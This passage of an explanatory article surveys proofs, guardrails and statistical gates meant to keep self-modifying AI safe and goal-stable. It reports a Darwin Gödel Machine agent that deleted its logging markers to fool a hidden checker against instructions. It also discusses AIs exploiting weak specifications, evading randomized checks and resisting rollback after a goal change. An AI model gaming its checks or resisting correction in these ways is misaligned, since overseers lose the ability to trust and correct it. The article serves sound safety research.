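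ARIA changed course because AI advanced quickly and agreement on gatekeepers looked unlikely, not because anyone had shown that the mathematics couldn't work. The change therefore left open whether a gatekeeper could control a powerful AI. The new plan is mainly about what AI produces, such as code and control systems, and much less about the AI's own goals. Ammann assumes that AI agents can be very helpful without anyone trusting them blindly, but lists as an open question whether the leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

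### When proofs become cheap

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications, and so far he has been right about the proofs. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected with the prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

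Nobody has to read the whole proof to trust the result. A mathematician can read the statement of the theorem, check the definitions it uses, and leave the rest to the proof checker. The statement is short: all the zeros of the function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a particular line. Mathematicians had agreed on this statement for more than 160 years, and thousands of experts would have noticed a mistake in the definition of the function.

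A theorem about an AI's goals has no such history. A developer who wants to prove that the hospital AI's next edit preserves its goal could choose among several candidates:

- *The file that names the goal doesn't change.* This is easy to state and prove. It would also have been true of the edit that lost the patients in ambulances.
- *The new version places exactly the same orders as the old one in every situation.* This is precise, and it preserves whatever goal the AI had. But it forbids any improvement in the orders.
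- *The new version causes no more shortages than the old one would have.* This allows improvement, but the developer has to define a shortage and supply a world model that covers suppliers, epidemics and people's reactions to the AI.
- *The new version has the same goal.* This is what the developer wants to know, but for a trained network nobody has turned it into a formula.

A better prover would make the first two theorems easier to prove, and it might make the third practical if someone supplied the definitions and the model. It can't be used on the fourth until someone defines the terms.

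Making proofs easier to produce could make a careless specification more dangerous. ARIA rightly expects feedback from a proof checker to be much harder for an AI to exploit than feedback from tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But an AI can still exploit the theorem itself. For example, "The count is correct for every patient on the list" is true if the list is empty, so an AI that searches for the easiest program to prove correct may well write one that leaves the list empty. A more capable AI will find subtler shortcuts.

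AI can also translate ordinary language into formal statements, but somebody has to judge whether the translation is faithful. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to train a translator on mathematical literature. The system treats a translation as correct if it can prove the translated statement and if that statement helps to prove other results just as the original does. This could work well in mathematics, where each theorem is connected to many others and a bad translation would soon cause problems in other proofs. A requirement such as "Patients should get their medicines" has no comparable set of known consequences to test a translation against, and a translation that is too weak will be easier to prove than a faithful one.

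Ammann writes that as proof becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people write specifications and expose hidden assumptions. It is also studying how people with different interests could agree on how much risk to accept. Proof cannot settle some questions a hospital might face, such as whether a shortage of painkillers for a hundred patients is worse than a shortage of insulin for one.

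AI may be most helpful as a critic. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could look for cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. If one draft counts everyone with a bed and another counts everyone with a medical record, the AI could point out that they differ on patients in ambulances, and a person could choose between them. But if both drafts leave out people the hospital treats at home, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

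## Theorems that turn measured errors into a limit on harm

A proof can limit the probability that an AI causes harm even if the AI learned its goals imperfectly, provided that its errors stay below some size. Developers would measure the errors and put them into the proof's formula to get a probabilistic guarantee. Researchers have tried this for an AI that lets people switch it off, and for a guardrail that blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high.

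### Five utilities in order of priority

An agent that protects its current utility function will do so even if that function is wrong. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, therefore tries to guarantee *corrigibility*, people's ability to correct the AI or shut it down. Nayebi takes the definition from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible AI shuts down when asked, doesn't interfere with the off switch, doesn't try to get itself shut down, builds only corrigible successors, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

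The theorems are about a game with an off switch. In each round, the AI and a person each see part of the situation, and the AI may send the person a message. It can then act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or shut itself down. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off.

The AI maximises a weighted sum of five utilities. These example weights satisfy Nayebi's conditions:

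| Utility | How the AI scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down | 3 |
| Switch access | A penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works | 1.6 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 1.5 |
| Caution | A penalty of up to 1 for side effects, compared with doing nothing | 1 |
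| Usefulness | Between −1 and 1, depending on how well the task goes | 0.01 |

The gaps between the weights are meant to create a strict order of priority. If the AI acts without approval instead of waiting, it loses 2 × 3 = 6 points on deference. Even with the largest possible gains in truthfulness (3 points), caution (1) and usefulness (0.02), it would still be 1.98 points worse off. By the same calculation, it would be 1.98 points worse off for lying and 0.98 points worse off for an action that gets the full caution penalty.

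The caution penalty depends on a list of things that the AI's actions should leave unchanged. In a 2026 workshop version of the paper, Nayebi put the AI's own utilities and weights on that list, which makes goal stability one of the things the AI values. But the penalty depends on what the AI expects to happen. The hospital AI didn't expect that merging two record formats would change which shortages it counted, so it would have expected no penalty.

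### From small errors to a limit on failure

Suppose that every lie leaves the AI at least 1.98 points below the best score it could have had. If it lies with probability p, its average score is at least 1.98p points below the best possible average. An AI whose average is within one-millionth of a point of the best therefore lies, on average, at most about once in two million rounds.

Nayebi applies this reasoning to acting without approval, lying and causing side effects, and adds up the results. For a single round,

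Pr(failure) ≤ (ε_plan + 4ε_learn) · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

Here ε_plan is how far the AI's average score falls short of the best possible, ε_learn is the largest error in its learned version of the total utility, and the Δs are the three margins. If both errors are one in a million, the limit is 0.000005 × 2.03, or about one in 100,000.

Over several rounds, the AI might misbehave now to gain something later. Let γ be the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one, and let M be the sum of the weights, 7.11 here, so that the score for a round is always between −M and M. The AI can't gain more than ε₀ = 2Mγ/(1 − γ) later, and the theorem requires every margin to be larger than this. The limit over T rounds is then

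Pr(any failure) ≤ (ε_plan + 4ε_learn/(1 − γ)) · D · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where D is 1/(Δ₁ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₂ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₃ − ε₀).

Nayebi's conditions on the weights and margins can all hold only if γ is below 0.1, so the AI has to care less than a tenth as much about the next round as about this one. That also makes the limit grow more than tenfold with each added round. With γ at 0.05 and both errors still at one in a million, it grows like this:

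| Rounds | Limit on the probability of any failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.07% |
| 3 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 5 | Over 100%, so no guarantee |

The limit grows so fast because later rounds hardly affect the AI's total score. An AI could behave terribly in round seven and still be within a millionth of the best total. To keep the limit below 1% for just ten rounds, both errors would have to be about 6 in 10^16, but the hospital AI makes forty thousand edits. The theorem therefore can't support a long series of self-modifications, though someone may find a better proof. This doesn't show that such an AI would misbehave by round five.

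The theorem is also meant to cover an AI that creates other agents, but it defines creation so that every new agent inherits the same utilities and weights. This assumes the part of goal stability that is hardest to establish. A program can copy a file of weights exactly, but nobody knows how to copy a utility function into a successor that learns its goals through fresh training.

Nayebi proves that a corrigible AI can do more harm than good, and that an AI can be beneficial without being corrigible. For a corrigible AI to be beneficial as well, the person has to switch it off whenever its plan looks worse than doing nothing. The theorem's guarantee of benefit over several rounds also requires the AI to be as useful as possible in every round. Even then, the formula allows no error.

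### Where the errors would come from

For language models, Nayebi suggested in the 2025 version measuring deference by the probability the model assigns to stopping, truthfulness by checking its statements against retrieved documents, and side effects by distances between the model's internal states. Nayebi thought the signals for honesty and caution worked in chats of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but that agents working for hours would need richer data. In the 2026 version, Nayebi cautions that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

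The theorems require the largest error in any possible situation, although the paper's abstract describes the input as a mean squared error. Tests of these signals would mostly produce average errors. For example, a truthfulness signal could be perfect except in one situation in a million, where it scores a lie as the truth. Its error there is 2, so its mean squared error is only 0.000004. But truthfulness has a weight of 1.5, so the largest error in the total score is 3, and the limit for even a single round is far above 100%.

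An AI that searches for high scores is also likely to find that one situation, because it can score well there by telling a lie that counts as the truth. The AI could then lie often even if the average error on ordinary test cases is tiny. The planning error is no easier to measure, since measuring it requires knowing the best score any policy could achieve.

### Agents that someone has tampered with

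These guarantees no longer apply once an attacker has overwritten the AI's utilities. Nayebi uses the halting problem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. A further result extends this to algorithms that can consult an oversight scheme such as debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides in front of a judge.

The problem becomes decidable if the checker looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Nayebi states that a randomised check can then run in a reasonable time, and that a developer could prove the result to an outsider without revealing the AI's weights. The check is supposed to certify that the probability of a violation is exactly zero, which random trials can't do. An agent that misbehaves only when a hundred coin tosses all come up heads would almost certainly pass as many trials as anyone could run.

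### Acting on the most cautious plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before each action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail serves as the verifier in the guaranteed safe AI framework.

The guardrail considers many hypotheses about how the world works. Each has a *prior*, its probability before any data arrive. The guardrail multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Each rescaled result is the hypothesis's *posterior*, its probability given the data.

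Suppose the hospital AI wants to reduce its stock of insulin, and the guardrail has three hypotheses about the supplier:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is reliable | 90% | 1% |
| The supplier is sometimes late | 9% | 20% |
| The supplier is about to fail | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of a shortage, weighted by the posteriors, is 3.6%, which is too low if the supplier is sometimes late. The cautious rule multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by the chance of a shortage under that hypothesis, then uses the hypothesis with the largest product. The products are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.009, so the guardrail uses the hypothesis that the supplier is sometimes late, which puts the risk at 20%.

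Bengio and colleagues prove that if the observations are independent draws from one source and the true hypothesis has a prior above zero, then after enough data this estimate is never below the true risk. This is because the true hypothesis eventually gets the highest posterior, and from then on another hypothesis can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. However, the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and if the supplier really is about to fail, today's estimate of 20% is much too low.

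### When the data are not independent

The hospital AI's observations aren't independent, because its orders affect which deliveries it sees next. The guardrail for this case keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and uses the highest risk that any of them predicts. A hypothesis is plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all more probable hypotheses. With α at 5%, the set contains the first two hypotheses about the supplier, and the risk estimate is 20%. With α at 0.5%, it contains all three, and the estimate is 90%.

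Let δ be the chance of failure that the developers will accept. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every time and for every proposed action.

The proof is similar to the argument about martingales and secure goals. If the true hypothesis generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior probability never rises. Suppose its prior is 1 in 1,000, so this quantity starts at 1,000. The chance that it ever reaches 100,000 is at most 1%, because otherwise its expected value would have risen. So there is at least a 99% chance that the true hypothesis's posterior never falls to 1 in 100,000.

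The 1% covers the guardrail's whole lifetime, so it doesn't grow with the number of edits. But the risks of the edits the guardrail allows still add up. To keep their total below 1% over forty thousand edits, the guardrail would have to block any edit whose risk is above about one in four million under even one plausible hypothesis.

### The prior on the truth

The developers have to supply the prior of the true hypothesis. No test can measure it, and they choose the priors without knowing which hypothesis is true. If they guess that the truth has a prior of one in a million and want 99% assurance, α has to be below one in 100 million. The guardrail would then have to take into account some very far-fetched hypotheses, a few of which would probably predict disaster from almost any edit.

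If the true hypothesis is missing, its prior is zero and no α satisfies the condition. With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on whichever hypotheses come closest to predicting the observations. But a hypothesis can predict nearly all observations well and still be wrong about harm. For example, one that omits ambulances might predict every ward's stock almost perfectly. Bengio and colleagues hope that later versions can use partial explanations, which might remove the need for one hypothesis that is right about everything.

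They also consider two hypotheses that differ only in whether they predict harm itself or the system's records of harm. No data can separate the two as long as the records are accurate. If the records fail, the data will favour the hypothesis that predicts the records. After the hospital AI's merge, for instance, the count would show no shortages among patients in ambulances, and the guardrail would learn to treat such patients as safe.

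The guardrail could still prevent the first failure. If α is small enough, both hypotheses are very likely to be in the plausible set until then, and the guardrail can block the action if the true hypothesis treats tampering with the records as harm. But that hypothesis must also predict that the action will damage the records, and nobody foresaw that the merge would do so.

### The exploding slot machine

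Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has up to ten features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An agent learns from its winnings which arms are good, but the machine explodes if a single payout is too large, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the guardrails start with the same prior probability for each. The true list is therefore always among the hypotheses they consider, which makes this test much easier than using the guardrails in a hospital.

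In 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each setting, the guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were common. When α was close to 0, it blocked nearly everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. For values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that simply averaged over the hypotheses, and sometimes did worse on both explosions and winnings. For the theorem to give even 90% assurance here, α would have to be below about 0.0001, where the guardrail is extremely cautious.

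The researchers also checked how often the estimated risk was at least as high as the true risk. For large values of α, this happened more often than the theorem guaranteed, but only because the guardrail overestimated the risk of safer actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, it usually underestimated the risk. A single error rate across all actions would have hidden these underestimates, which were the most serious errors.

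### A predictor with no goals to preserve

Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their *Scientist AI* would be a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. If the design worked, the predictor would have no goals to keep stable. Any goals would be in separate code that calls the predictor, where people could read them.

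LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that Bengio leads, is developing the idea. It plans to train the predictor to treat most text only as evidence that somebody said it. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe shows only that the company said so. The training would also never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. A developer would break this rule by releasing several versions and keeping the one that led to the fewest complaints.

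In July 2026, the team published a safety theorem for the predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, group all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind a guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They prove that

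Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the share after training would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, because a share that is at most C · R in every band is also at most C · R overall.

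The difficulty is showing that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect C to be small because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, and R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

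They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single flaw, such as treating flattery as harmless, could cause thousands of these mistakes at once. R would then be at least the share of predictors with that flaw, which might be one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues argue that such widespread errors would usually move a predictor into a different band, but this wouldn't necessarily reduce R, because R is the largest share in any band.

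Developers could test the claim by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would show that R isn't small, but finding none wouldn't prove that R is small.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior, not by what would actually happen. If nothing in the data suggests that merging two record formats could lose patient records, even a perfect predictor would approve the merge. Bengio and colleagues exclude such mistakes from the theorem, along with deliberate misuse and attacks that use cleverly worded questions.

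### How close current models come

The ideal posterior takes too much computation to calculate, so nobody can directly measure how far a predictor is from it. It is easier to check whether a predictor's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, if a machine has one of three faults, the probability that it breaks down should equal the sum of three products, each the probability of a fault times the probability of a breakdown given that fault. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven current language models for all these numbers in separate conversations. None of them had Scientist AI training.

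The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the sums by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which remained when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, less consistent answers tended to be further from the truth. A guardrail could therefore use inconsistency as a warning sign even when nobody knows the right answer.

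But a consistent answer can still be wrong. Potash also used only questions whose true probabilities were between 10% and 90%, whereas the hospital's guardrail would have to recognise risks of one in four million. An error of 1.5 percentage points is about 60,000 times that risk.

LawZero has yet to show that its training method works at scale. In July 2026, it announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components. According to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. Those models may have goals of their own, and the 2026 theorem covers only the predictor. A capable agent could propose thousands of plans until it found one whose danger the predictor underestimated, so the guardrail's errors could be much worse in use than in testing.

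## Statistical tests for accepting each self-modification

A Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is worth making, and nobody can find such proofs for most changes to a modern AI. Recent systems test each change instead. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that relies on test scores alone and has no guarantee. Later researchers have added statistical guarantees to the tests.

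### Keeping whatever scores well

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites the program. In each round the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few children. That agent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks. Any version that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

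After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. It also beat the original agent on a second benchmark and when run with other language models. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected them and ended this lineage.

Most versions were tested on only 60 tasks. If an agent solves half of them on average, luck typically moves its score by about six percentage points, so a small gain is weak evidence of improvement. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by the performance of whole family lines of agents, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), but it still depends on test scores.

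A high score can be misleading for reasons other than luck. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used their system to stop agents from faking the use of tools. The language model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result without running anything. The agent's code put special markers in the log around every real use of a tool, and a checker treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign of faking. One version got a perfect score after only two changes by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. This did not fix the underlying problem. The researchers had hidden the checker from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it.

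*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the harm done when an AI keeps every change that raises its score, including those that raise it only by luck. Small language models solved maths problems by following written instructions. In each round, a separate language model proposed a change to the instructions, and the system tested it on the same 40 problems. The system still accepted 13 to 21 changes in each run where no large improvement was available. On 120 fresh problems, 72 to 100% of these changes didn't help, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by about five percentage points.

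PACE replaces this rule with a betting game. The gate gives both versions the same problems and ignores any that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with an imaginary $1 and, on each remaining problem, bets half its money on the new version, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the new version is no better, the expected amount never grows, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The gate accepts the change if it reaches $20, which takes at least eight wins. It can check its total after every problem and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee.

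When ZayxShawn hid one real improvement among useless proposals, PACE accepted only that improvement. But the 5% limit applies to each proposal separately. If the hospital AI made 40,000 useless proposals, the gate could accept as many as 2,000 of them on average.

### A limit on the chance of any mistake

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which they revised in 2026, set a limit that covers the AI's whole lifetime. Their gate handles each attempted change in four steps:

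1. The AI proposes changes and screens them in any way it likes.
2. The gate freezes the chosen candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the statistical test. It also reserves an error level for this attempt, which is the highest probability with which the test may accept a candidate that is no better.
3. The gate runs both versions on the same freshly drawn cases.
4. The candidate replaces the current version only if it passes the test. The attempt uses up its error level either way.

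Let α_k be the error level for attempt k. The theorem is that if the error levels add up to at most d, then

Pr(the gate ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement) ≤ α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + … ≤ d.

The proof only adds the probabilities, so the attempts don't need to be independent. The AI can use everything it learned from earlier attempts to choose the next candidate, as long as each test is valid given that history. This ensures that the individual risks have a finite sum, which keeps the risk in the accumulation formula from growing without limit.

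One suitable schedule is

α_k = d/[k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), all the terms cancel except the first, and the total is exactly d. If d is 5%, the first three levels are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the thousandth is about one in 20 million. Failed attempts must also count toward k, and restarting the system must not reset it. Otherwise the AI could keep submitting a useless change until it passed by chance.

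The gate also needs enough evidence to recognise a real improvement. For a simple test on a score between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that a candidate with a true gain of μ passes with probability at least 1 − β if the number of paired evaluations n satisfies

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))².

With d at 5% and a 90% chance of accepting a real improvement, this gives:

| Attempt | 10-point gain | 1-point gain | 0.1-point gain |
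|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2,400 | 240,000 | 24 million |
| 1,000th | 6,300 | 630,000 | 63 million |
| 40,000th | 8,300 | 830,000 | 83 million |

A point here is one percentage point of the score. The lifetime guarantee requires surprisingly little extra evidence. The thousandth attempt needs less than three times as much as the first, even though its error level is 500,000 times smaller. Confirming small gains takes far more evidence. A score from 0 to 100 has room for only a hundred one-point gains, so most of the hospital AI's forty thousand edits would have to bring much smaller gains or none. If the whole range were divided equally among the edits, each would add 0.0025 points, and confirming the last one would take about 130 billion paired evaluations.

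These figures are for a cautious test that allows the scores to vary as much as possible. A better test can need far less data. Suppose the two versions get the same result in 97% of cases, and the new one does better in 2% and worse in 1%. A test that uses only the cases where the results differ could confirm this gain of one percentage point on the first attempt with a few thousand pairs.

The gate would also reject an edit that tidies the database without improving the score, however safe it was. Under the theorem, any edit that isn't an improvement counts as a mistake.

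### What the lifetime limit costs

Wu and colleagues first tested their gate on a problem with known answers. A program had to choose a setting for a numerical method that calculates areas under curves, and its score was the share of 36 tasks it solved accurately enough. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 proposals each, a quick check on eight sampled tasks accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of runs. The full gate accepted none and reached a slightly higher final score (77.7% compared with 75.8%), but it used almost nine times as many evaluations. A gate that tested every change at a flat 5% level also accepted no non-improvements, and it used slightly fewer evaluations than the full gate. When the tasks demanded more accuracy, even the quick check accepted no non-improvements.

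In a second set of simulations, some proposed changes helped, some did nothing and some did harm. The flat 5% gate accepted at least one non-improvement in 3.35–3.95% of runs, and the lifetime limit reduced this to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect. It also blocked many useful changes. In one setting with weak gains, it accepted about 0.3 real improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for the flat gate.

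The researchers also tried the gate on a real image classifier. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, was 11.9 points more accurate on 25,000 paired draws, and the gate accepted it. The second had scored 0.4 points higher during development, but in the confirmation test it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. The procedure can therefore work with a trained network, but two attempts are too few to show how often it fails. In the 2026 revision, the researchers also stopped counting some results from earlier experiments as certified improvements because the plotted statistical bounds didn't support that claim.

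If the amount of evidence per attempt is limited, improvement eventually stops. For example, if the gate can compare two versions at most 512 times, even 512 straight wins can't justify accepting a change once the error level falls below 1 in 2^512. Wu and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, in which the AI accepts only finitely many changes however long it runs. Good changes become unlikely to be accepted well before that limit. In their simulations, a candidate that truly wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45% had only a 4.6% chance of being accepted on the tenth confirmation attempt, and no valid test with 512 comparisons could have raised that chance above 14.6%.

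*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AIs that rewrite their harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. It proposes a validation rule under which such an AI can reliably adopt changes, and finds that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how good the AI can become.

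### Limiting the share of bad changes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a weaker guarantee to accept more improvements. Its gate, TRUST, limits the *false evolution rate*, the expected share of accepted changes that reduce performance by at least a stated amount.

TRUST starts with an error budget and allocates a share of it to each proposal. The error level for a proposal is its share multiplied by one more than the number of changes accepted so far, up to a fixed maximum. After nine acceptances, the same share therefore allows an error level ten times as high as at the start. A language model decides which proposals look promising enough to get more of the budget. If it chooses poorly, the AI may miss improvements, but the guarantee still holds.

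Gao and colleagues compared five gates on question-answering and programming tasks. They used three benchmarks and two language models, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. The averages were:

| Gate | Share of accepted changes that didn't help | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.59% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.11% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, first version | 0% | 2.8 |
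| Statistical Gödel Machine, second version | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 |

The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine used different tests, and together they accepted only three changes in all their runs. This isn't surprising, since each benchmark had only 200 validation examples. With d at 5%, the sample-size formula guarantees a 90% chance of accepting the first candidate only if it gains at least 34 points.

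TRUST did much better in practice than its theorem guarantees. Gao and colleagues set the limit on the false evolution rate at 30% and counted only losses of 10 points or more towards it. The measured rate of 2.78% uses a stricter definition, which counts every accepted change that failed to improve performance, but it is not a guaranteed limit. The theorem also assumes that reusing the same examples in every round inflates scores by no more than a chosen amount, and they have no method for finding the right amount from data.

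The tolerated losses can add up over many changes, because TRUST compares each candidate only with the version just before it. Ten changes that each lower the score by nine points would together lower it by 90, yet none would count as a failure. Wu and colleagues credit Jean Feng and colleagues with an earlier study of this kind of decline, called bio-creep, in repeatedly updated medical AI. Also comparing every candidate with the original version would prevent this decline.

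A limit on the expected share of accepted changes that are bad is weaker than a limit on the chance of accepting any bad change. The share is zero if no accepted changes are bad and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value can't exceed the probability that at least one is bad. A 1% limit on that probability therefore also limits the expected share to 1%. The reverse doesn't hold. If an AI always accepts a thousand changes and exactly one is bad, the expected share is only 0.1%, but the chance of accepting a bad change is 100%.

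For most software this is a sensible compromise. If the hospital AI adopts a slightly worse forecasting method, it can replace that method next week, and the good changes make up for the loss in the meantime. But if one edit in a thousand gives the AI a different goal, the other 999 only make it better at pursuing that goal. The changed AI also writes all the later proposals and may resist a return to the old version. The gate should therefore limit the chance that an irreversible change of goals ever happens, even though it will then reject more improvements.

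### Classifiers and sound verifiers

Developers could also train a classifier to predict whether a proposed change is safe. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether such a classifier could let an AI accept safe changes forever while keeping the total risk finite.

Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts change n if the change is unsafe, and t_n the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The aim is for the δs to have a finite sum and the ts an infinite one. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any group of measurements that safe changes sometimes produce can also come from unsafe ones. Under a further condition on how different the two distributions are, a standard inequality gives

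t_n ≤ C · δ_n^β,

where C is a constant and β is less than 1. To reduce the risk from unsafe changes, the gate must therefore accept fewer safe ones.

For example, suppose the classifier gives each change a safety score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width whose averages are one standard deviation apart. Then C can be 2.72 and β can be 2/3. If the risk the gate allows falls as 1/n², then t_n is at most 2.72/n^(4/3), and these bounds add up to less than 10. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten on average, however long it ran.

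The impossibility theorem covers *power-law* schedules, in which δ_n is at most c/n^p for some p above 1. It doesn't cover every schedule with a finite total. If the risk falls more slowly, as 1/(n(ln n)²), the best classifier may be able to accept an unlimited number of safe changes. Scrivens therefore also calculates the most that a classifier can achieve over a fixed number of changes N with a total risk budget B:

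U = N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

Here Δ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve is below x. With a million changes and a budget of 1, the best policy is to allow each change a risk of one in a million. The gate must require a score 4.75 standard deviations above the average for unsafe changes. If Δ is 1, this threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the average for safe changes, and about 87 in a million safe changes reach it. A sound verifier that recognises half of all safe changes would accept 500,000 in a million and never accept an unsafe one.

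The improvements counted here are safe changes, some of which might be useless. The budget is also generous, because if all million proposals were unsafe, the classifier would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one. With a budget of 0.01, it would accept only about two in a million safe changes.

But the comparison depends heavily on the distance between the averages. If they were five standard deviations apart instead of one, the same formula would give about 600,000 accepted changes, more than the verifier accepts in the example. Scrivens reports distances below 0.1 in three physical control systems, which would make classifiers much worse than in the example. Nobody has measured the distance for changes to an AI's goals.

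Scrivens also gives an example of a sound verifier. It starts with a system whose safety has been established with some margin m, and uses a number L such that moving the parameters by a distance x never reduces the margin by more than Lx. Any change that keeps the parameters within m/L of the original is then safe. If the margin is 10 and L is 2, the AI may move its parameters up to a distance of 5 from the original.

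Like a classifier, this verifier only accepts or rejects changes. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe changes exist within that distance, so the overlap assumption is false there. Whether the theorem applies to a gate depends on whether the gate can identify a region that contains no unsafe changes, and a classifier that uses only a few summary measurements usually can't.

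The region also limits how far the AI can improve, which is useful for goal stability. However many changes the AI accepts, it must stay within the same distance of the original. To go further, somebody must establish that a new starting point is safe.

In the paper's largest test, Scrivens applied the method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The AI could change only a small add-on with 147,456 parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 changes tested inside the region were safe, and the verifier would accept about 35% of safe changes.

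But Scrivens only estimated L, by trying 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five for safety. This doesn't rule out a much steeper direction among so many parameters, so the claim that the verifier never accepts an unsafe change depends on the estimate being high enough. Scrivens has a proven value of L only for systems with up to 17,408 parameters. The definition of safety also falls far short of defining a goal, since an AI could start hoarding medicines without becoming any worse at predicting text.

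### What it would take to certify a goal

The statistical tests all certify an average score on cases from a fixed source, using an evaluator that the AI can't change. Each of these features causes problems when the tests are used to certify a goal.

An average score can improve while something important gets worse. Suppose one update gives the hospital AI a better planner, which raises its score by three points, but also makes it stop counting patients in ambulances, which lowers the score by 0.1 points. The score still rises by 2.9 points, so even a perfect test of the average would accept the update. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that safety checks need to separate the lasting changes within an update. That might reveal the missing patients, but only if there is a test that covers them.

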